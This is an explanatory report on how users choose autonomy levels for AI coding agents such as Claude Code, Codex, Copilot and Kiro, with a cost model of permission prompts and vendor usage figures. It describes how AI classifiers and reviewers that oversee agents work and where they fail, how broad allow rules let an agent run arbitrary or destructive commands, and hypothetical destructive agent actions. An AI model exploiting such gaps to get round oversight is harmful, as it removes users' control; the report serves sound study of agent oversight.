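# How well users choose the autonomy level of an AI coding agent

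## What an autonomy setting on a coding agent controls

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work directly on a software project. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro. Because a command can delete files or send data over a network, these products have an autonomy setting, which lets the user choose in advance which actions the agent may take without asking. The setting ranges from requiring approval for nearly every action to requiring none, and the user can usually change it with a keystroke or a menu.

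Whether people choose well depends on the setting they pick and on how well they would supervise the agent under it. The vendors' documentation shows which settings are available, but not which ones people pick or how well they would supervise.

### One task under four settings

A test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right result. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the test and the source file, runs the test suite to see the error, edits the source file and runs the suite again. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro used to handle this same task. It paused for approval before running the tests, again before editing the file and again before rerunning the tests. Each pause is a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action.

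Real sessions are often less tidy. The agent may have to download a package that the project needs. Or its first attempt may go wrong, and it tries to run `git reset --hard`, a command in the version-control program Git that discards uncommitted changes, including any the developer made by hand.

Under manual approval, the user answers a permission prompt before most edits, commands and network access. An allow rule lets a kind of command run without a prompt. A rule for `npm test`, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests, would remove two of Kiro's three pauses and leave the one before the edit. In classifier-reviewed mode, a second AI model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. In bypass mode, which many users call "yolo" mode, actions run without approval from the user or a second model. The table shows the task in Claude Code, using the rules in Anthropic's *Choose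 a permission mode*.

| Step | Manual approval | Manual approval plus a rule for `npm test` | Classifier-reviewed mode | Bypass mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the test and the source file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the test suite, twice | Prompt each time | Runs | Classifier decides | Runs |
| Edit the source file | Prompt | Prompt | Runs without review | Runs |
| Install a package listed in the project's lock file | Prompt | Prompt | Classifier decides; allows by default | Runs |
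| Run `git reset --hard` | Prompt | Prompt | Classifier decides; blocks by default | Runs |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the mode's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Changes to ordinary files inside the project skip the classifier, so it doesn't stop a bad fix. A developer who turns this mode on delegates the check for danger and postpones the check for quality.

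An allow rule can cover a single command, such as `npm test`, or every command that begins with `python`, which is close to no restriction because the agent can then run any program it writes in that language. Claude Code therefore suspends such broad rules while the classifier is on and restores them when the user switches to another mode. Deny rules, which forbid actions, apply even in Claude Code's bypass mode, and in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool they apply even when the user has allowed everything else. Claude Code's bypass mode still prompts the user in a few cases, such as before a command that would delete the user's home directory, though the user can turn that prompt off. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

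### What the agent can reach, what it must ask about, and who answers

An autonomy setting combines three controls that are easy to confuse, and Codex has a separate configuration entry for each. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the *sandbox mode* determines what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, and the *approval policy* determines when it must stop and ask. A third entry, `approvals_reviewer`, sets whether the user or another AI agent answers those requests.

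A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's behavior. In the usual Codex configuration, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary directories, and they have no network access. The agent can therefore read, test, edit and retest in the failing-test task without a prompt, whereas the same work brings three prompts under manual approval. Approvals are still on, but only downloading the missing package triggers a prompt, because it requires the network.

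The number of prompts a person sees is a poor gauge of how much freedom the agent has. Codex accepts the approval policy `never` with any sandbox mode. With a read-only sandbox, the agent never prompts anyone and cannot change anything, which suits automated checks on a server. The flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (alias `--yolo`) also turns off prompts, but it lets the agent do whatever the user's account can do. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode avoids prompts by refusing every action that would otherwise have caused one.

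Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the documentation for agents in the code editor VS Code, warns that the editor's sandbox restricts terminal commands but does not cover every tool an agent can call. It also describes rules that approve terminal commands automatically as a convenience and "not a security boundary", because a disguised command can get past the pattern meant to catch it.

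An autonomy setting can change who answers the agent's requests for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The main agent keeps the same sandbox and approval policy, but a second Codex agent judges its requests to cross the sandbox boundary. This reviewer reads a condensed transcript that includes the output of earlier commands, which gives it more information than Anthropic's classifier has. Anthropic removes such output from what its classifier reads so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot address the classifier directly.

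The products also differ in what happens when the reviewing model does not approve, and this decides how much supervision is left for the user:

- In Copilot, the model can only wave a request through. Everything it does not classify as clearly safe goes to the user.
- In Kiro, the model allows, blocks or asks. Giri and Raina report that in a week of internal use about 30% of actions went to the model, which passed about 2% of those on to the user and blocked under 1%.
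- In Claude Code, the classifier blocks the action and the agent looks for another way. Prompts come back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.
- In Codex, a denial tells the agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, Codex ends the agent's turn.

A Copilot user still has to judge the doubtful cases, and perhaps only those, whereas a Claude Code user may go a whole session without judging any.

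In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, security researchers Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents, including Codex. They found that the commercial products often push users toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that offers little transparency or control. The criticism of AI reviewers seems partly right for coding agents. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets users edit it, and Anthropic publishes long lists of what its classifier blocks. But individual decisions are harder to understand, because in most Claude Code sessions the stated reason for a block is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

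### The settings in four products, December 2026

| Product | Where a new session starts | Classifier-reviewed mode | Bypass mode | Sandbox on the user's machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Classifier-reviewed mode | Auto | Bypass permissions | Optional |
| Codex | User approves actions that leave the sandbox | Auto-review | Full Access, `--yolo` | On |
| GitHub Copilot | Manual approval | Assisted permissions | Allow all | Optional |
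| Kiro | Prompts for many actions that no rule covers | Approve for me | `trust-all-tools` | Optional |

Claude Code's starting mode has changed twice in a few months. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, based on its own safety tests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283. Claude Code also has a manual approval mode called Manual, a mode that accepts file edits and common file commands but prompts for most other commands, and a plan mode.

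The Codex row is based on OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, and Microsoft's November list of Codex presets in VS Code matches it. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control. Kiro's classifier-reviewed mode dates from November 10 and is off by default.

GitHub (2026) announced on October 26 that Copilot's assisted permissions were generally available in its command-line tool, its desktop app and VS Code. In this mode, a language model evaluates each request to run a command, open a web address or access a file path. Developers do not always choose the mode themselves, because administrators of company accounts can forbid "Allow all", disable the assisted mode or set the mode in which new sessions start. In the separate Agents window of VS Code, sessions that work in their own copy of the project (a Git worktree) always run under "Allow all". The local sandbox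 that GitHub (2026) released on October 7 can restrict access to files, networks and stored credentials under any of these modes. It is off by default in the Copilot app, where GitHub (2026) introduced it in September.

Similar names refer to different settings across products, which can mislead anyone who uses more than one. In Claude Code, "Auto" means that a classifier answers approval requests. In OpenAI's documentation, the "Auto" preset is the ordinary configuration, where the user answers them and the sandbox provides most of the protection. "Autopilot" in VS Code skips approvals entirely.

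### Older scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, defined ten levels of automation, graded by how much a machine may do alone. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. Manual approval corresponds well to level 5 and bypass mode roughly to level 7. Classifier-reviewed mode has no obvious place because the scale describes one human and one computer, and in this mode a second computer approves the actions.

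*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels of autonomy by what the user does. An *operator* directs the work and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent needs consent, for example before a risky action. An *observer* watches the agent and can stop it. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have a user who approves its steps.

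The same person can hold several of these roles in one coding session. In the failing-test task under Copilot's assisted permissions, the developer is an observer while the tests run and becomes an approver if the model flags the package. Because a setting assigns roles action by action, a single autonomy score can't show which role the user has for each action.

### Choosing a setting, answering a prompt, and supervising without prompts

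Users who choose an autonomy setting are deciding about actions that nobody has seen yet. They must predict what the agent is likely to try and how carefully they would read the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. Answering a prompt requires judging only one action, with the command in view, so a person could be good at one task and bad at the other.

A user who only wants to get past one prompt may also change what the agent can do for the rest of the session. When Claude Code asks about a shell command in Manual mode, it can offer a button that approves the command and also switches the session to auto mode. Copilot's command-line tool has offered an option that approves a tool for the rest of the session. In GitHub's own example, a user who chose this option when asked about deleting one file also allowed `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the folder. Copilot in VS Code now suggests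 narrower approvals, such as for the exact command or for commands that start with the same words.

Besides answering permission prompts, a user can supervise an agent by approving its plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, and edits normally stay blocked until the user accepts the plan. The user can first rewrite it in a text editor. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently engage more with plans, but the gap is weak evidence that they catch more errors in them, because a plan leaves far more room for differences of taste than a request to run tests.

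A user can watch the agent's output and interrupt when it goes wrong, but this requires being at the screen and understanding the output. Stating limits in the conversation helps somewhat, because Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises using a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

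Finally, a user can review the result afterwards. Anthropic recommends its edit-accepting mode to people who prefer to read all the changes together, in an editor or with `git diff`, which lists every altered line. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate branch, commit often and read the changes before accepting them. Reviewing afterwards may well be the best form of supervision for the failing test, because the developer sees the whole fix and can undo it. But it is too late if the agent has already sent a password off the machine or emptied a database. Preventing those actions requires a sandbox, a rule or a reviewer to block them beforehand.

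## When a setting fits the person supervising

Manual approval takes the user's time at every prompt and helps only when the user refuses something harmful. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the agent tries something harmful, how much damage would follow and how likely the user is to notice. An autonomy setting *fits* when it has the lowest expected loss, counting both damage and time, of the settings available to that user for that task. Expected loss is an average over many similar sessions, so an afternoon without damage in bypass mode doesn't show that bypass mode fits.

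### A cost model of approval

A small model needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an action the agent proposes is harmful.
- *L* is the loss, in dollars, if a harmful action runs.
- *h* is the user's catch rate, the share of harmful actions the user refuses.
- *c* is the cost of answering one permission prompt.

In bypass mode, each action carries an expected loss of p × L. Under manual approval, the user pays c for every prompt, and the harmful actions that the user misses still do their damage. The cost per action is therefore c + (1 − h) × p × L. Manual approval beats bypass mode when

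h × p × L > c.

The left side is the average damage that the user's refusals prevent per prompt, and the right side is the burden of a prompt. The break-even catch rate is c / (p × L). A user with a lower catch rate would do better to turn the prompts off.

A classifier catches a share *q* of harmful actions. It also blocks a share *f* of harmless ones, and each false alarm has a cost *a* because the agent has to find another route or the user has to step in. Classifier-reviewed mode therefore costs about (1 − q) × p × L + f × a per action. Manual approval costs less only when h exceeds q + (c − f × a) / (p × L). As long as a prompt costs more than the average false-alarm cost per action, the user has to catch more than the classifier does, by enough to make up for the extra time.

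### Three users at three levels of risk

In a hypothetical example, a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt, so c is $0.17. One action in 10,000 is harmful and destroys $10,000 worth of work, about a month of one developer's time. The expected loss is $1 per action, so the break-even catch rate is about 17%.

The example compares users who catch 90%, 17% and 5% of harmful actions. The 17% rate is close to what Anthropic measured in testers early in a session, and the 5% rate is close to what it measured after 50 or more prompts. For the classifier, q is 83% and f is 0.4%, the rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code's auto mode. A false alarm costs $5, or five minutes. The table gives the expected cost of 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful on average. The $100 column stands for work in a sandbox on a disposable copy of the project, and the $1,000,000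 column for work with access to a company's production systems.

| Setting | Loss of $100 (sandbox) | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $1,000,000 (production) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass mode | $100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Classifier-reviewed mode | $217 | $1,900 | $170,200 |
| Manual approval, user catches 90% | $1,710 | $2,700 | $101,700 |
| Manual approval, user catches 17% | $1,783 | $10,000 | $831,700 |
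| Manual approval, user catches 5% | $1,795 | $11,200 | $951,700 |

In the sandbox, bypass mode is cheapest for everyone, because even a perfect reviewer would spend $1,700 worth of time to prevent $100 of damage. With production access, the careful user should choose manual approval and the other two should use the classifier. In the middle column, the classifier is cheapest for all three users. If a product has no classifier, the careful user in the middle column should choose manual approval, the 5% user should choose bypass mode, and the 17% user has no reason to prefer either.

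Even the best setting in the production column leaves an expected loss of more than $100,000. If the task doesn't require production credentials, taking them away from the agent would save more than any improvement in the user's attention.

Some of these rankings are sensitive to the assumptions. If a false alarm cost less than about $2, the classifier would beat bypass mode in the sandbox too. The classifier's catch rate matters more. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode's miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks was far higher than the rate Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode doesn't review file edits. At a catch rate of 50%, classifier-reviewed mode would cost $5,200 in the middle column, and the careful user should go back to manual approval.

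Ten seconds may also be too low an estimate of the time each prompt takes. A developer who has to stop other work, read the command and recall what the agent was doing could easily lose a minute. At $1 per prompt, a reviewer who caught everything would only break even with bypass mode in the middle column.

Allow rules can change the result more than switching modes does. Suppose all the risk lies in one action in 20, such as deletions, network access and pushes to a shared repository, and the user writes rules that let everything else run. The user then sees 500 prompts instead of 10,000, and the break-even catch rate falls from 17% to under 1%. The careful user's cost in the middle column drops to $1,085, well below the classifier's. Even the 5% user would do slightly better than in bypass mode, although the classifier would still be much cheaper. But the user has to know where the risk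 is. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` would restore much of it.

### When light supervision is correct

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that people are complacent only if they check an automated system less often than would be best. Many automation researchers would call someone complacent for approving prompts after barely a glance, but by this standard one must first work out how often that person should check. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best rate will be looking elsewhere some of the time. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word unfair, since the real fault may be a badly designed system. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their complaint that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

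Light supervision of reliable automation may therefore be correct. In the middle column, manual approval is worth the careful user's time only if more than about one action in 53,000 is harmful. If harmful actions are rarer than that, bypass mode serves that user better. The 5% user reaches this point with a much less reliable agent, at about one harmful action in 3,000.

Users can also decide how closely to read each prompt. A two-second glance costs about $0.03, so 10,000 glances cost about $330. If those glances catch 5% of harmful actions, they prevent $500 of damage in the middle column, which makes glancing slightly better than bypass mode. The 5% user in the table does worse because they spend ten seconds on each prompt and catch no more. A user with a low catch rate may therefore be using their time sensibly, and an observer who sees only the missed command cannot tell whether the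 user spent two seconds on it or ten.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out a standard of this kind for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned a penalty to the way people divided their attention and applied it to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred higher penalties, but they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. The best strategy in their model didn't depend on the automation's reliability, so in some kinds of work greater reliability doesn't justify less checking. It does in the approval model, because every check carries a penalty and helps only if the action is harmful.

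A user can also check a command without noticing what is wrong with it. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference on aviation safety, points out that detecting a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and on how much evidence the observer wants before acting. A developer may read every word of a command that deletes a database and still approve it because the name looks like a test database's. The catch rate h combines attention, knowledge and willingness to refuse. The combined figure is enough for choosing a setting, but someone trying to raise it would need to know which part is weak, because slower reading won't help a user who doesn't know what `git reset --hard` does.

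### Too little autonomy is also a poor choice

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced terms for the two ways of relying on automation badly. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) summarizes research that found people are prone to both.

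A coding agent setting with more prompts is safer only if the person answering them is good enough at catching harmful actions. Otherwise, choosing it is disuse, though it can look like caution. In the middle column, the 5% user pays $11,200 with manual approval and would pay $1,900 with the classifier. Most of the difference is damage, because this user misses 95% of harmful actions and the classifier misses 17%.

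According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In the example, the classifier blocks about 40 harmless actions out of every 10,000 actions and, on average, 0.83 harmful ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A user who noticed this might reasonably conclude that the classifier is useless and switch it off. Switching it off would be expensive in the middle column, where the false alarms cost $200 and the classifier prevents $8,300 of damage. It would be the right choice in the sandbox, where the classifier prevents only $83 of damage.

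Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how people will perform in what remains of it. The human's role is then a by-product of the automation. A developer who must answer a stream of prompts about shell commands arguably has such a role. Fit compares only the settings a user can choose, so a person can choose well even when the available settings are poor. An employer who forbids every mode except manual approval may leave the 5% user with no good option.

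In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) explain misuse and disuse partly through trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

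They add two properties of trust that matter for coding agents. Trust has good *resolution* when it changes as much as the automation's capability does. If an agent is much better at renaming a variable than at redesigning a payment system, a developer who trusts it about equally with both tasks has poor resolution. Trust has high *functional specificity* when it distinguishes between the automation's functions and modes. Allow rules let a user act on specific trust, for example by letting the agent run tests freely but requiring approval before it pushes code.

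A setting is only an indirect measure of trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior that also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the automation. A developer who distrusts an agent may still choose bypass mode because a deadline is close.

Calibrated trust is also not enough to make a setting fit, because it concerns only the automation, not the user's own performance. A user might know exactly how often the agent does harm but believe their own catch rate is 90% when it is 5%. In the middle column, this user would choose manual approval over bypass mode expecting to pay $2,700 but would pay $11,200. Such mistakes seem likely. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites work by Horrey, Lesch and Garabet on people's tendency to be overconfident and inaccurate about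 their own performance and workload.

### What the cost model leaves out

The least certain number is p. It varies with the agent, the task and whether hostile text in a file or web page has influenced the agent, and users have no good way to look it up. SKYbrary notes the same difficulty with monitoring in general, where the best checking rate is very hard to define rigorously. The uncertainty matters less at the extremes. For the careful user, manual approval beats bypass mode in the sandbox only if more than one action in about 530 is harmful, and with production access if more than one in about 5 million is. A large error in p would not change the choice between those two settings in either case, but in the middle column a tenfold error could reverse it.

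Harmful actions are also too rare for users to learn much from them. At the example's rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would encounter one about every five months. For most of that time, a user who catches 90% of harmful actions would have nearly the same experience as one who catches 5%, and both might conclude that their setting works.

A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1,000,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100. A large company can perhaps average its losses over many projects, but a freelancer can't if one such loss would bankrupt them. The freelancer should use more protection than the table suggests, preferably by limiting what the agent can reach.

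The model also assigns every loss to the user. Suppose a leak of customer data does $10,000 of damage, of which the developer bears $1,000. The developer's expected loss is then $0.10 per action, less than the cost of a prompt, so bypass mode is better for them than manual approval, however good they are at reviewing. If customers' losses are included, careful review would prevent $0.90 of expected damage per action for $0.17. A setting can therefore suit the user and be bad for other people.

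Finally, h can fall during a session because people stop paying close attention after many prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. If a user's h starts at 17% and falls to 5%, manual approval breaks even with bypass mode at the start of the session and loses money later. Each unnecessary prompt takes ten seconds and also makes the user less likely to catch a harmful command later. This strengthens the case for using prompts only where the risk is high.

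Removing prompts could also cause harm in the long run. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in industrial process control. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people familiar with a system and leaves them the rare and difficult cases. A developer who sees only the doubtful commands may likewise become worse at judging them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this comparison but calls it "analogical rather than measured".

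### What a direct test needs

A direct test of how well users choose would have to measure the catch rate, the chosen setting and the task's risk for the same people. No published study appears to have done so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers' practices, found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. Good reviewers may be asking for prompts and poor ones avoiding them, which would be sensible, but people could equally be keeping one habitual setting whatever the task. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the developers' catch rates.

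Researchers could first record which settings developers choose in their own projects over several weeks. To estimate L, they would also record what the agent could reach in each session, such as production credentials or files without a backup. They could estimate p roughly from the agent's logs and use the time between a prompt and its answer as a lower limit for c.

The researchers could measure h by occasionally replacing the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did in its test. One replacement per session is enough to estimate a group's average but too few for a useful estimate of one person's rate. Even with 20 replacements, a person whose true catch rate is 17% would typically refuse one to seven of them, giving estimates from 5% to 35%. Participants who kept seeing dangerous commands would start looking for them, so the replacements would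 have to be rare and the study long.

Users of bypass mode see no prompts, so they have no catch rate to observe. The researchers would have to randomly assign some of these users' sessions to manual approval, and do the same for users of classifier-reviewed mode. They should also count refusals of harmless commands, because a user who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no work done. Comparing early and late prompts within a session would test whether attention fades, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists as a hypothesis for future work. The same paper proposes that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. A low catch rate at prompts could therefore understate how well these developers supervise, so the test should also count harmful actions they stop by interrupting.

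Approval rates could not replace any of this. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of prompts, only 0.01 percentage points less than a user who approves everything without looking.

With these measurements, the researchers could calculate which setting has the lowest expected loss for each person and task, and compare it with the one the person chose. The difference in expected loss would show how much a poor choice matters, which a count of mismatches would not. If participants estimated their own catch rate and the agent's error rate beforehand, the researchers could tell whether poor choices come from misjudging themselves or the agent. The study should also compare users' choices with a single setting imposed on everyone, because users might choose better than chance and still do worse than they would under a well-chosen default.

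## Which settings people use, according to vendors' usage data

Several companies that make coding agents published figures from their usage logs in 2026. Anthropic has published the most. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, about half of command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and users approved 97% of the permission prompts they still received. These figures show which settings people pick. They show much less about how well people supervise the agents, although the vendors often draw conclusions about that too.

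### Sessions that start without approval

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The share was lower in Kiro's command-line tool, where Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of interactive sessions in one sample week began with `trust-all-tools` on. Neither company reports how many of these sessions ran in a container or another sandbox. In the cost model, bypass mode had the lowest cost of any setting in a sandbox and the highest with production access, so the 25% figure doesn't show whether most of those choices were sensible or reckless.

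Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both developers who once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test` and those who run every session in bypass mode.

Usage shares also depend on vendors' defaults. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained that the editor kept switching to Auto-review, its classifier-reviewed mode. The reply in the support thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explained that Cursor's permission prompt has a checkbox for Auto-review, ticked by default, and that clicking "Run" without unticking it turns the mode on. Cursor has also made Auto-review the default for new users, as Anthropic has with auto mode. The number of people in classifier-reviewed mode is therefore a poor measure of how many chose it. The bypass figures are more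 informative, because neither Claude Code nor Kiro starts in bypass mode unless someone has turned it on.

### Allow rules that permit almost anything

Users can also exempt particular kinds of commands from manual approval. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line tool had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic puts rules that allow every shell command at 5%, and rules such as `python:*` or `node:*`, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice, at another 43%.

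A rule such as `python:*` lets the agent run any Python program without a prompt, including a short one typed directly on the command line. For example, the agent could run `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('src')"`, which deletes a project's source folder. Other Python programs could read a password file, send it over the network or start any other command on the machine, although a sandbox would limit the damage. A developer who has this rule and expects a prompt before deletions will get one only if the agent uses a deletion command such as `rm` directly.

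Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Almost everyone who has created a rule has given the agent nearly unlimited access if the figures cover all active users, while about 24% of active users have done so if the figures cover only those with rules. A count by the security company UpGuard (2026) fits the second reading better. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any program in Node.js (a system for running JavaScript) and 2.6% allowed the agent to start a new shell, so at most 31.5% contained at least one of these rules. The sample is unusual because developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories. Each file also covers only one project, so the share of people with such a rule in any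 of their projects could be higher.

UpGuard found that 22.2% of the files allowed any use of `rm` and 29% allowed any use of `find`. Allowing `find` is riskier than it looks because its `-exec` option runs another command on the files it finds. Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule.

Some of these rules are probably by-products of answering prompts. According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to save a rule after asking about similar actions several times, and a rule broad enough to match the next variation may match everything. The offer treats repeated approval as a preference, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such approval may instead reflect fatigue.

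Inexperience with the tools is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) examined how people inside OpenAI use Codex. A "sizable minority" allowed all commands that begin with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start a second agent with no restrictions.

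### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It concludes that "many users are clicking through reflexively rather than reviewing each command". Giri and Raina found that Kiro's agent asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or running a command) and that users approved 97.1% of the requests.

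Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't show that they review carelessly, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if harmful actions were rare. If one prompt in 1,000 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.1% of prompts. Users refuse 3%, which is 30 times as many, so at least 29 of every 30 refusals would have another reason, such as dislike of the agent's approach.

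The cost model's notation makes the problem clearer. As before, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful and *h* is the user's catch rate. If *r* is the share of harmless actions that the user refuses, the approval rate is

1 − p × h − (1 − p) × r.

With p at 0.1% and r at 2.9%, a user who catches every harmful action approves 97.0% of prompts, and a user who catches 5% approves 97.1%. A small change in r would hide that difference. The published rate for Claude Code rose by four points between March and August, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The agent may have improved, users may have become less attentive, or Anthropic may have changed how it calculates the rate.

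An average approval rate can also hide large differences between users. If four in five users approved every prompt and the fifth refused 15% of them, the overall rate would still be 97%.

AI reviewers are a useful comparison with human users because they don't get tired. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have produced prompts under manual approval, and the AI reviewer approved 713 of them. Trębacz and colleagues give no approval rate for human users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews.

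| Reviewer | Requests reviewed | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code users, March 2026 | Permission prompts | 93% |
| Claude Code users, August 2026 | Permission prompts | 97% |
| Kiro users | Permission prompts in the command-line tool, one week | 97.1% |
| Kiro's AI reviewer | Actions that no rule covered, one week of internal use | About 97% |
| Codex's AI reviewer | Requests to leave the sandbox, internal use | 99.1% |
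| Cursor's AI reviewer | Actions that needed a judgment in context | About 96% |

The reviewers judged different actions, and the AI reviewers make mistakes, so we can't tell from the table how many requests were really harmless. But high approval rates are evidently normal when most requests are routine, whether people or models review them. Vendors interpret similar rates as a sign of fatigue when people review the requests, but as a sign that the product is working smoothly when a model does.

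All four companies published these figures while promoting an AI reviewer as the remedy for too many prompts. That is a reason to be cautious about their explanations, though little reason to doubt the counts. Anthropic has more direct evidence of inattention from an experiment that placed a dangerous command among ordinary prompts.

Users reject 39% of plans but refuse only 3% of prompts. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, though taste and the number of decisions in a plan could also explain it. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans, even if they read plans no more carefully than prompts.

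### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people's use of agents changes with experience. The researchers analyzed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's API, which customers use to build products on its models. Claude did much of the classification, and the researchers could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy constraints.

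Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

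Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check actions beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It could instead mean that experienced users supervise less, and that their extra interruptions only partly replace the approval prompts they have turned off.

The comparison doesn't show that individual users changed their habits. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve and the rest never do. If the first group is about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who get that far, even if no one changes their habits.

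The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it was published had averaged about five a day. People who run several agents at once accumulate sessions quickly and have little time to answer approval prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the default also contributed. At the time, Claude Code started in manual approval, so some of the increase may come from users finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

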